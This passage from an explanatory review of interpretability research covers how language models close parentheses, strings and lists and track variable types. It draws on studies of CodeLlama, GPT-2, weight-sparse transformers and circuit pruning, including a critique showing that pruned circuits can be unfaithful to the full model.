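contribution(*t*) = *m* × (*v* · *u*ₜ)

where *u*ₜ is the vector that the model uses to score *t*. The dot products never change. A larger *m* stretches all the contributions by the same factor, and a negative *m* reverses their order. Among the four parenthesis tokens, a neuron can therefore put only two in first place: the one with the highest dot product when *m* is positive, and the one with the lowest when *m* is negative.

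L19N11 promotes different tokens depending on the sign of its coefficient. Its vector's dot product with `)` is among the ten lowest in the vocabulary, and its dot products with `)))` and `))))` are among the fifty highest. On prompts that need one parenthesis, the coefficient averages −1.04, which raises `)` because the dot product is also negative. On prompts that need four, it averages 1.29, which raises `))))`. The neuron reached 70% on both templates.

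When the coefficient is positive, however, `)))` rises too. If the dot products were 0.5 for `))))` and 0.4 for `)))`, a coefficient of 1.29 would add about 0.65 to the right token and 0.52 to the wrong one. Other components could easily outweigh this difference of 0.13.

### Reliable components outweighed by unreliable ones

Rai and colleagues argue that models make these errors because their less reliable components together contribute more than the components that favour the right token. GPT-2 XL, for example, never closes three parentheses correctly, yet its head L30H16 ranks `)))` first among the four tokens on at least 70% of the same prompts. The head also ranks the correct token first at least 70% of the time for one and two parentheses. More than a dozen of the model's other heads reach 70% only for four parentheses, which is weaker evidence because a head that always preferred `))))`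 would do the same.

Each logit is a sum, so whenever the wrong token wins, the contributions in its favour must be larger. The more substantial claim is that the model already contains reliable components, and that giving them more weight would correct its errors. Rai and colleagues tested this with a method called RASteer, which ranks components and then steers them:

1. Group the components by the number of training templates on which they reach 70%, and put the most general group first.
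2. Within each group, sort them by F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the templates.
3. Take the top few and multiply each one's output by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0 before adding it to the residual stream. The development prompts determine the factor for each model.
4. Use the same components on every prompt and at every token position, because in practice nobody would know in advance how many parentheses the model needs to write.

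Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on three and four parentheses. With sixty heads amplified, every model reached about 100% on all four templates, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. Accuracy on one and two parentheses stayed almost perfect, so RASteer was doing more than adding a general preference for longer tokens. Amplifying neurons helped much less. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying sixty neurons had no effect on accuracy for three parentheses, while amplifying five heads raised it from 0% to 100%.

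RASteer's failure to correct GPT-2 Small remains unexplained. GPT-2 Small has as many heads that reach 70% on four parentheses as GPT-2 Medium, which RASteer did correct, and the F1 scores of the two models' top sixty heads are similar.

The researchers compared RASteer with the unsteered models and with a second baseline, which used activation patching to find a circuit for each template and then ranked heads by their average effect. The corrupted prompts replaced one opening parenthesis with two, which changes the number of closing parentheses needed. Amplifying the top heads from this ranking worked about as well as RASteer in models with more than a billion parameters, but it did not help the three smaller GPT-2 models when four closing parentheses were needed.

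The comparison somewhat favored RASteer, which could use the four-parenthesis training prompts for every model. Finding a circuit required prompts that the model answered correctly, so the researchers found no four-parenthesis circuit in Llama 2 or any GPT-2 model. This difference cannot fully explain the circuit ranking's failures, because the ranking still worked in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2.

Another reason is that a circuit includes heads that do intermediate work, and amplifying them can reduce accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying RASteer's top ten heads raised accuracy on four parentheses to about 100%. Also amplifying five circuit heads from earlier token positions reduced it to 4%, and using ten such heads reduced it to nearly zero.

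In Pythia, the two rankings shared only one of their top five heads. Amplifying the other four from either ranking was enough to reach about 100%, so no single set of heads is the sole mechanism for this task.

These results support the claim that the models contain usable information about the right answer. They are weaker evidence about what causes the errors, because amplifying good heads can compensate for a fault without revealing what it is. A more direct test would be to turn down the heads that favour wrong tokens and leave the others unchanged. RASteer also amplifies heads at every position, so some of its effect may pass through later layers. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate the gains, and that their additive account may miss components that suppress noise.

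### Effects on programming and arithmetic

To check for side effects, the researchers amplified the top 20 heads while the three seven-billion-parameter models attempted HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems. CodeLlama solved one fewer problem (30.48% to 29.87%), Pythia solved one more (10.36% to 10.97%) and Llama 2 solved nine more (11.58% to 17.07%). RASteer did little harm, but only Llama 2 improved noticeably, and the scores don't show whether better parentheses were the reason. Amplifying up to 60 heads lowered accuracy by 1 to 1.5 percentage points in CodeLlama and Pythia.

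Rai and colleagues also tried RASteer on arithmetic with two numbers, such as completing a product after an equals sign. (A later section covers arithmetic neurons across formats.) They kept the numbers and answers to 500 or less so that each answer was a single token. There were no templates to generalize across, so they ranked heads by recall alone and amplified the top 30.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
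|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 17.50% → 17.50% | 19.66% → 23.66% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 25.41% → 31.66% | 0% → 2.50% | 14.41% → 34.66% | 19.91% → 34.75% |
| "GPT-3 8b" | 82.33% → 84.33% | 87.91% → 88.00% | 74.08% → 80.08% | 78.16% → 79.91% |

"GPT-3 8b" is probably a mistake for Llama 3 8B, which is in the study's list of models. The largest gain was 20.25 percentage points, for multiplication in Pythia, but Pythia still got about two-thirds of these problems wrong. GPT-2 XL improved only at division. Amplifying reliable heads corrected parentheses almost completely, but it cannot give a model an ability it largely lacks.

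### What an attention pattern can show

Both parentheses studies used attention patterns to interpret L30H0. The pattern can be read as a standard parsing method, in which a program keeps a stack of open brackets, adds each new one to the top, and removes it when its match arrives. The top of the stack is always the innermost open bracket, which corresponds to the call that L30H0 attends to.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how reliable this kind of reading is. It used Dyck languages, which consist of balanced brackets of one or more types: `[()]` is valid, but `([)]` is not. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open, and a bounded Dyck language limits it. Each token is a single bracket, so a model mainly has to identify which type to close, whereas CodeLlama has to work out how many closing parentheses to write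 at once.

The researchers trained small two-layer transformers on strings with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most did not attend mainly to the innermost open bracket. Attention patterns varied widely between models that differed only in their random starting weights. Across 40 such models, the average squared difference between two models' patterns on one test string was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

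Wen and colleagues also proved that many attention patterns can work. Suppose the first layer records the type and depth of each bracket. Matched pairs no longer affect which bracket should close next, so the second layer can cancel their contributions. This is possible if the difference between the attention scores for an opening bracket and its match is the same whichever closing bracket the head attends from. The head then always weights the two in the same ratio, so opposite value vectors of the right sizes will cancel. In `([]`, for example, the contributions of `[` and `]` cancel and leave only `(`.

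Uniform attention meets this condition because all the scores are equal. Models that Wen and colleagues trained with uniform attention exceeded 99% accuracy. The attention pattern of such a model gives no information about how the model handles brackets.

An attention pattern can also look meaningful without helping the model do its task. The researchers trained a four-layer model to copy Dyck strings, and one of its layers attended to closing brackets. That attention does not help with copying, since the residual stream already carries each bracket towards the output.

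Wen and colleagues say their results do not contradict circuit-level studies of particular models. Their warning applies to components examined in isolation, and the evidence for L30H0 includes both its attention pattern and its output, which favours the right token. But neither parentheses study shows that this output depends on the call the head attends to most. The head could get the count from another position that it attends to less.

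A stack-like pattern sometimes does reflect how a model matches brackets. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer models on a Dyck language with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of ten. The first layer used broad attention to compute the depth at each position, and the second used that depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket. CodeLlama could use similar steps, with L30H0 performing the second.

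Friedman and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a simplified description of a head still holds on unfamiliar inputs. They reduced the second layer's queries and keys to four dimensions. On bracket structures from training, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original. On new structures its predictions often differed from the original's, which were almost all correct. Another simplification, which put all the attention on the highest-scoring bracket, matched the original up to the nesting depths seen in training. At greater depths it was slightly more accurate than the original.

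Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in code. They trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially for closing brackets and repeated names. The match was not clearly worse on more deeply nested Java. The researchers suggest this is because other cues in human-written code also help predict which bracket comes next.

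The description of L30H0 is also a simplification, based on short synthetic lines of Python. The 20 prompts that CodeLlama got wrong would be a good test of it. If L30H0 still favours the right token with nine to eleven opening parentheses, the error comes from other components; otherwise, the head's own count fails at that depth.

### The steps before layer 30

Direct logit attribution covers only the last step, so it shows that L30H0 favours the right number of parentheses but not how the model computed that number or passed it to layer 30.

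Rai and colleagues patched attention heads only to build their baseline, but the results give some idea of how much happens earlier. In CodeLlama, a circuit for four parentheses needed 152 heads to reach a faithfulness of 0.91, with each head tallied once for every position where it mattered. For three parentheses, five heads were enough to reach 0.97. Both circuits kept every feed-forward layer, so these results cannot show whether those layers do the counting.

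At least two explanations fit the evidence. Earlier layers may store the nesting depth at each call, and L30H0 may copy it from the innermost open call. Or an earlier head may combine all opening and closing parentheses into a single total, as uniform attention does in a Dyck model, and L30H0 may read that total from the last position.

Patching could distinguish between them. In a prompt that needs three closing parentheses, a researcher could replace the residual stream at the innermost open call, just before layer 30, with its value from a prompt that needs four. If L30H0 then favours `))))`, it is reading a stored depth from that position. If it still favours `)))`, the count probably comes from elsewhere. The next section describes a complete circuit that researchers have traced in a much smaller, weight-sparse model, where it computes the nesting depth of a list.

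## Closing strings and lists in a model trained with few nonzero weights

The studies of CodeLlama found a head that favours the right number of closing parentheses, but they did not find the steps that lead up to it. Those steps are hard to trace in a dense model because every neuron reads from and writes to the whole residual stream, which gives each one thousands of connections to check. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by training small transformers on Python code with nearly all the weights forced to zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. They then looked for the circuits that these models use to close strings and lists.

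### Keeping only the largest weights

The models have much the same design as GPT-2. Most have eight layers, a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions and a context of 256 tokens. After every update, the training program keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps the same fraction of entries in every matrix, about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

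Training computes updates for all the weights, including those set to zero, so a zeroed weight can become nonzero again if an update makes it one of the largest. Training starts with a dense model and gradually lowers the fraction of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of the run. The researchers also limited activations, though less severely, keeping only the largest quarter at each point.

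Two versions of GPT-4 wrote the training data, which consisted of 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive Python and 25 billion tokens of code closer to ordinary Python. Some of the smaller experiments used only the simple code. These models are much smaller than CodeLlama, and their training data also makes them narrower.

Researchers don't need a sparse autoencoder to study a weight-sparse model, because its neurons and channels serve as the features. (A channel is one dimension of a vector, such as the residual stream or a head's query.) Researchers still have to show that a circuit contains the right neurons and channels.

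### Pruning a model down to a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. The table shows five of them.

| What the prompt contains | Possible next tokens |
|---|---|
| A string opened with a single or double quote | The matching closing quote |
| A flat or nested list | `]` or `]]` |
| An unfinished list or dictionary | `,` or `:` |
| A `for` loop or a `while` loop | `in` or `:` |
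| `while True` or `return True` | `:` or a new line |

For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still make the choice. A node in these circuits is a single neuron, a single channel of a head's query, key or value, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges. On the docstring task, ACDC used whole attention heads as its units, which are far coarser.

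The search gives every node a mask that switches it on or off for all prompts and all token positions. The method mean-ablates any node that is off, using its average over the training data. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise

task loss + *λ* × number of nodes kept

where *λ* sets the penalty for size. An on/off switch has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the method substitutes the slope of a smooth curve when it calculates the updates. The results depend heavily on settings such as *λ*, and the researchers ran 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task to find good ones.

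The task loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the model's probability for the correct token. Gao and colleagues usually pruned until the loss reached 0.15. If the model gave the correct token the same probability on every prompt, that probability would be about 86%, since e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86.

To test whether sparse training helps, the researchers pruned a sparse model and a dense model that predicted Python about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. The comparison uses single neurons and channels as units in both models, which favors the sparse model. A dense model may spread one concept over many neurons, and its circuit might look smaller if measured in different units.

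The researchers also ablated the circuits while leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance on the tasks fell severely, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, also describes the quote circuit as both necessary and sufficient.

Mean ablation has an advantage over activation patching here, because patching misses anything that two paired prompts share. For example, both prompts in a pair about variable types use the same variable name, so patching would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that patching made good scores easier to reach but gave less satisfying circuits.

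A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights predicted code better and had smaller circuits. Making a model sparser without changing its width shrank its circuits but made its predictions worse.

### Matching a quotation mark

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. They used activation patching to check their descriptions of individual nodes. The next section covers one of the three circuits, which tracks the type of a variable.

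The simplest circuit closes a string such as `print("hello` with the right kind of quote. In this model's vocabulary, an opening parenthesis and quote form a single token, either `("` or `('`, and the model has to choose between `")` and `')`. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works as follows:

1. The embedding of the opening token marks the quote as single or double.
2. Two neurons in the MLP of layer 0 convert this into two signals in the residual stream. Channel 985 is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of quote. Channel 460 is a quote-type classifier, which is positive for `("` and negative for `('`.
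3. At the end of the string, head 82 in layer 10 looks for the opening quote. Its key comes from the quote detector, and its query is a positive constant, so it attends to the position where the detector is active.
4. The head's value comes from the quote-type classifier. The head copies this signal to the final position, where a positive value favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

Suppose the detector causes the head to put 90% of its attention on the opening quote. The head copies the classifier's value, which is +1 at a double opening quote, −1 at a single one, and 0 at every other position. It therefore writes +0.9 for a double quote and −0.9 for a single quote.

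Gao and colleagues are confident in this account for the prompts in their task. They also tested part of it on ordinary training text, where replacing the head's query with a constant raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, while removing the query raised it by 0.000147. The constant therefore reproduces most, but not all, of the query's effect on loss.

On training text too, the head's signal is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers chose this example because it was unusually clear, and said that other nodes respond to more than one thing.

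Their account doesn't explain what happens in a file with several strings. If the detector were equally active at every opening quote, its signal wouldn't make the head attend more to the latest one, so the head could mix the signals from a single and a double quote. Either the model also uses some information about how far back each quote is, or the circuit works well only when the context has one relevant string.

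The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because so few edges are left over, Gao and colleagues think someone could find this circuit by following the weights, without first writing a task to search for it.

### Estimating the depth of a list

A second circuit determines whether the model outputs `]` to close a flat list or `]]` to close a nested one. As with CodeLlama's parentheses, a single prediction determines how many brackets the model closes. Gao and colleagues are reasonably confident that the circuit works in three steps.

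**Detecting brackets.** The embedding of `[` writes to three channels of the residual stream. Head 125 in layer 2 adds them up in one of its value channels, which becomes active at every opening bracket.

**Averaging.** Head 125 has a query close to zero and the same key at every position, so it gives every token equal attention. It therefore averages the bracket signal over the context and writes the result to residual channel 1249, where a larger value means a more deeply nested list.

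**Applying a threshold.** The average is a continuous number, but the model has to choose one of two tokens. Head 80 in layer 4 makes this choice with an attention sink, a learned term that takes up attention without contributing any output. The share of attention left for the text is

share = Σ e^(*sᵢ*) / (e^*b* + Σ e^(*sᵢ*))

where *sᵢ* is the attention score for token *i* and *b* is the score of the sink. The depth signal determines the head's query, so it raises or lowers the scores. In a flat list they stay far below the sink's, and the head writes almost nothing. In a nested list they rise far above it, and the head writes a signal that favours `]]`. With a single token to attend to, a score 3 below the sink's would give the text about 5% of the attention, and a score 3 above it would give the text about 95%.

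This account includes no step that subtracts closed brackets, so channel 1249 seems to hold the density of opening brackets, which often correlates with nesting depth but is not the same. A circuit like this would not be enough for CodeLlama's harder prompts, where some calls are already closed.

The account is also simpler than the model. Layer 3 repeats much of the averaging and adds to the same channel. The researchers removed its contribution and scaled up layer 2's to compensate. To check that layer 3 was only adding more of the same signal, they replaced its output to the channel with a multiple of layer 2's. This raised the loss on training text by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the output to zero. They simplified a later MLP layer in a similar way. Gao and colleagues say such rescaling needs care because it can hide cases where a node has several functions.

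The main part of the circuit uses six channels, which have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The parts left out of the description add 1,217 more, so finding this circuit without a task to guide the search would probably be hard.

### Long lists and misleading comments

If the model estimates depth from an average over the whole context, changing the context should change its output, even if the depth stays the same. The numbers below are illustrative and assume the model writes `]]` whenever the average is above 0.18.

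| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 8 | 0.125 | `]` | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 16 | 0.125 | `]` | `]]` |
| Short flat list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]` |

The longer nested list has the same average as the short flat list, so no fixed threshold could separate them.

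Gao and colleagues found both kinds of error in the real model. On long nested lists, even the unpruned model wrongly predicted `]`, an effect they call context dilution. These errors varied with the size of the signal in channel 1249, as the account predicts. When the researchers placed a code comment with unmatched opening brackets before a flat list, the model wrongly predicted `]]`.

Dense models that predict code about as well as the sparse one also made errors on long lists. Gao and colleagues did not report whether the misleading comment caused errors in those models too. The errors on long lists are consistent with dense models also averaging over the context, but they could have other causes, such as less reliable attention to a distant bracket. A comment full of brackets would test for averaging more specifically because it changes the average while keeping the list short.

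These errors are stronger evidence for the circuit than its low task loss. The researchers had fitted the masks to the task's prompts, so good performance on them was partly guaranteed. The full model failed on long lists, which were not among those prompts.

### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to explain a dense model by training a sparse one to follow its computation layer by layer. They connected the two models with a bridge before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that converts them back. The decoder is linear, and the encoder is linear except that it keeps only the largest values.

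In addition to ordinary next-token prediction, the training has three goals:

- **Matching activations:** The encoder should predict the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and the decoder should do the reverse.
- **Dense to sparse:** If the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model takes over from there, the final predictions should match those of the dense model alone.
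- **Sparse to dense:** The predictions should also match when the sparse model runs first and the dense model takes over.

With *L* layers, there are 2^*L* ways to mix the two models. Training on all of them would take too much compute, so the method uses only mixtures that switch from one model to the other once.

A bridge can then carry an edit from one model to the other. The researchers choose a channel in the sparse circuit and measure how its activation differs between two prompts. At each token, they add to the dense model's activations

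*α* × (activation on the other prompt − activation on this prompt) × **w**

where **w** is the direction that the bridge assigns to the channel, after an adjustment for scale. The strength *α* runs from 0 for no change to 1 for the full difference.

They tested this on two tasks with a four-layer dense model and two four-layer sparse models bridged to it. For the quote task, they chose a channel that classified the opening quote as single or double, in a circuit resembling the one described above. When they gave the dense model a double-quoted string and applied the edit for a single quote, the probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

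The other task was to write a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. The chosen channel is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, which should end in a colon. On a prompt ending in `return True`, shifting the channel towards its `while True` value raised the dense model's probability of a colon, but less steeply than in the quote test. Gao and colleagues describe this as a partial edit.

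As with other steering experiments, success is only weak evidence that the dense model uses the same circuit. An edit could push the output towards a single quote without using the sparse model's steps, and the researchers chose the channels by hand after seeing which ones mattered. A stronger test would be to ablate the corresponding directions and check whether the dense model stops matching quotes.

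### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in tensor cores, which multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nonzero weights scattered through a matrix do not form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, tensor cores can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for all the other units together. Training also leaves many neurons permanently inactive, which wastes more compute.

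Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the efficiency gap, but they don't expect sparse models of this kind ever to match dense ones. They consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way or to explain one completely with bridges. They hope instead to build a series of interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3, or to train bridged models on a narrow set of important behaviours. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, and its abstract still described going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters as a challenge.

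Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* that sparse training and learned features both add substantial computation. Their method aims to extract circuits from existing dense models with less computation.

### A dispute over the pruned circuits

A small circuit can solve a task without showing how the full model solves it. Drori (2026) repeated the main experiments and found several examples of this, reported in a LessWrong post, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. Drori trained two-layer models on short English stories, including three sparse models with 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights, and pruned them on three tasks. Two tasks required choosing a pronoun, and the third a full stop or a question mark.

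The main result mostly held. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then tested whether the circuits matched the models they came from.

Drori tested pruning on a nonsense task. In the ordinary version, a prompt such as "when mia was at the park," should continue with "she". Drori changed the target to "when" for female names and "is" for male names. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the target word. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. This difference suggests that circuit size gives some information about what a model has learned, but the search can assemble a circuit for a task the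 model never learned.

Some components behaved differently after pruning. In one pronoun circuit, the full model's attention head attended mainly to the name. The pruned version had no query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes were active almost only on names. In another circuit, one node was negative on female names after pruning but positive on male names in the full model. A third circuit relied on a node that separated questions from statements, but in the full model that node did not separate them at the end of the sentence.

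Drori pruned only on prompts where the two people had different genders, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the correct pronoun refers to the first person, Leo. A circuit could therefore get the right answer either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The clearest test used new prompts where both people had the same gender, so the two rules gave different answers. The full model chose correctly on 81% of these prompts, so it could not have been relying on the opposite-gender rule.

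Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, which means they implemented the wrong rule. Runs with the same settings also produced circuits that behaved completely differently on these prompts.

Layer normalisation is one possible explanation for how small circuits can score so well. Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation scales up whatever remains, so a few nodes that each contributed little in the full model can have a large effect on the output. When Drori kept the scaling at its original values, the circuits needed for a given loss became much larger. These circuits also handled same-gender prompts better in the model with 3,072 dimensions, but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori found this surprising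 and noted that the settings chosen for each model might explain it.

Unlike the original study, these experiments used natural language instead of code, models with only two layers, and zero ablation, which usually produced smaller circuits than mean ablation. Drori later wrote that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though it needed about 100 nodes even for the simple pronoun task. When Miller and colleagues tested the docstring circuit with different kinds of ablation, they found that the choice can matter a great deal. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training itself is promising.

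The criticism applies most directly to the claim that sparse circuits are 16 times smaller, because that figure is an average over tasks, and for most of them nobody has checked by hand whether the pruned circuit matches the full model. It applies less to the list circuit. The account of head 125 does depend on uniform attention, and Drori showed that pruning can make attention uniform where the full model's attention was not. But the full model also failed on long lists, as it would if it averaged over the context. The quote circuit is between these two cases. Its output signal behaves as expected on ordinary code, but Gao and colleagues did not report an error in the full model that the circuit had predicted.

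Gao and colleagues had acknowledged some of the problem in their original study, where their circuits did not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. Mean ablation replaces each node outside the circuit with a single average, while causal scrubbing replaces it with values it takes on other text. Causal scrubbing also requires that any two activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. Gao and colleagues argued that mean ablation is still a reasonable test, because unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. Drori's nonsense task is evidence against relying on this argument when an optimiser chooses which nodes to remove, because the optimiser can search for the rare combinations that help.

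Gao and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. One commenter under the post, possibly from the original team, praised the examples of nodes changing roles but was surprised by the zero-ablation result because "in our experiments we generally found the opposite". Another commenter had seen similar problems in a different kind of circuit search and suggested a harder test, in which an adversary ablates whichever combination of the discarded nodes harms the circuit most and leaves the others running. A circuit that depends on removing exactly the right nodes would fail this test.

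### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed a single weight from an otherwise intact model, instead of pruning the model to a circuit, and tested which text the removal affected. They counted the weight as interpretable if a short description could predict which new text its removal would affect.

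Researchers set each weight to zero in turn and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. They gave these tokens, with up to eight neighbours on each side, to the language model Gemini 3 Flash, which generated 100 candidate descriptions. Each description was a short Python function that returns true or false at every position. For example, one weight in the sparse Python model matters when the current token is `import` or `from`.

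Two measurements show how well a description works. Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears when the weight is restored only where the function returns true. Inverse is the share that disappears when the weight is restored only everywhere else. The score is

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the function returns true leaves an increase of 0.0001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only at the other positions leaves an increase of 0.0008, so inverse is 0.2. The score is then min(0.9, 1 − 0.2) = 0.8, above the required 0.75. A description also fails if its function returns true at more than half of all positions, because a function that always returns true would get full recovery without explaining what the weight does.

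The researchers tested nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models: the sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on a broad mix of text. The last column below counts only weights whose descriptions held up reliably across ten samples of new text.

| Model | Interpretable on the original text | On one new sample | Reliably across ten |
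|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between 15.0% and 0.4% is partly due to other differences between the models, since one trained on simple Python and the other on mixed text. Drori's two models are a closer comparison because they trained on the same stories, and the sparse one still scored about six times higher. The study's abstract gives a higher range of 12 to 31% for sparse models. In both sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects were reliably interpretable.

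Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed the test. Some may be interpretable in ways that a short function cannot express. One weight in the quote circuit discourages the model from closing a string too early. The best description of this weight scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when they could also use up to eight previous tokens. Using other language models to write the descriptions changed the share of interpretable weights by up to about 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models by that share stayed the same.

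A good description of a weight predicts when the weight matters but doesn't explain what it computes. In one neuron that responds to numbers, the nine input weights had separate descriptions, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. These descriptions are more detailed than the label "detects digits", but they don't explain what the model does with the number of digits.

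## Remembering the type of a variable

The third circuit that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. Python programs add an item to a set with `.add` and usually extend a string with `+=`, so the right continuation depends on a line that may be far back. The following prompt is modelled on their task and should continue with `.add`:

```
def collect(words):
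    current = set()
    for word in words:
        current
```

If the second line were `current = ""`, the next token should be `+=`. Everything else is the same in both versions, so the model has to carry the variable's type from the assignment to the place where the program uses the variable. If a function contains both a set and a string under different names, the model also needs some way to link each name to its value.

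### Storing the name with the value

The circuit makes this link with two attention heads:

1. `set()` is a single token in this model's vocabulary. At that token, head 73 in layer 4 attends to the last few tokens and copies the embedding of `current` through one of its value channels. The residual stream at `set()` now contains the variable's name as well as its value.
2. When `current` appears again, head 26 in layer 6 uses its embedding as a query. The copied name provides a matching key at `set()`, so the head attends there and copies the type to the final position, where it favours `.add`. If the value is an empty string, the same steps favour `+=`.

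The name moves to the value because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the assignment, `current` comes before `set()`, so its position can't receive information from `set()`. The value token is the first position that can hold both the name and the value.

The induction circuit pairs two heads in almost the same way, but it would raise the logit of `set()` itself, whereas this circuit has to turn "set" into `.add`. The docstring circuit also stores a record of one name, `size`, at a later token, `shape`.

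Most of the sparse models have no positional embeddings, so their heads need another way to distinguish recent tokens from earlier ones. Gao and colleagues mention that some key channels grow steadily through the context, which makes their heads attend more to recent tokens, but they don't say whether heads 73 and 26 use such channels. If a program assigned `current` twice, head 26 would need something similar, because both value tokens would carry the name but only the later one would determine the variable's current type.

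The circuit uses four query and key channels and three value channels. These seven channels have 100 edges to the rest of the network, a count between those of the quote circuit and the main part of the list circuit. Some of these edges play no part in this task, and the researchers say the circuit may be difficult to understand without prompts written for the task.

The researchers are also less sure of this account than of those for quotes and lists. They only "believe", from inspecting the circuit, that the model uses the two steps. OpenAI's summary says that variable binding is harder to explain completely and that the explanation is partial.

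They also traced the circuit only on a version of the task in which the variable is always called `current`. The seven channels could respond to that name in particular, in which case `result` or `seen` would need other channels. Pruning on a single name makes this harder to judge, because the task doesn't require the circuit to keep anything that distinguishes one name from another. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* gives examples of pruned circuits that solve their task in ways the full model does not.

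A researcher could test this account by swapping the names stored at the two value tokens in a function that contains both a set and a string. If the account is right, the model should then treat `current` as the other type. Gao and colleagues checked individual nodes by patching but don't describe this experiment. A study of a different model includes a similar one.

### Following chains of assignments

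Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a dense transformer with 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters on artificial programs and nothing else. Each program has 16 assignments and a last line that asks for the value of one variable. Variables are single letters, values are single digits, and every character is a token. This is a shortened example:

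```
k = 2
b = 5
j = k
c = b
w = j
#w:
```

The answer is 2, and finding it takes three hops: from `w` to `j`, from `j` to `k`, and from `k` to 2. The lines for `b` and `c` are distractors. The real programs need between one and four hops. In early experiments with simpler programs, models learned shortcuts such as giving the number at the end of the longest chain, so the researchers generated programs with several long chains.

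During the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer was a digit, and its accuracy stayed near 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the model learned to give the number on the first line or, in some programs, the number on the second. These guesses are often right because long chains tend to start early in the program. At about step 14,000, accuracy began to rise again and reached 99%. The finished model gets more than 99.9% of new programs right. Five more runs with different random seeds went through the same phases.

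Wu and colleagues used activation patching to study how the finished model follows a chain. They changed the number at the start of the chain, for example from 2 to 7, and looked for activations that made the model answer 7 when patched into its run on the original program. In programs where the shortcuts fail, the number moves along the chain. In the example above, it would start at the token `2`, then appear at `k` in `j = k`, at `j` in `w = j`, at `w` in the last line, and finally at the colon.

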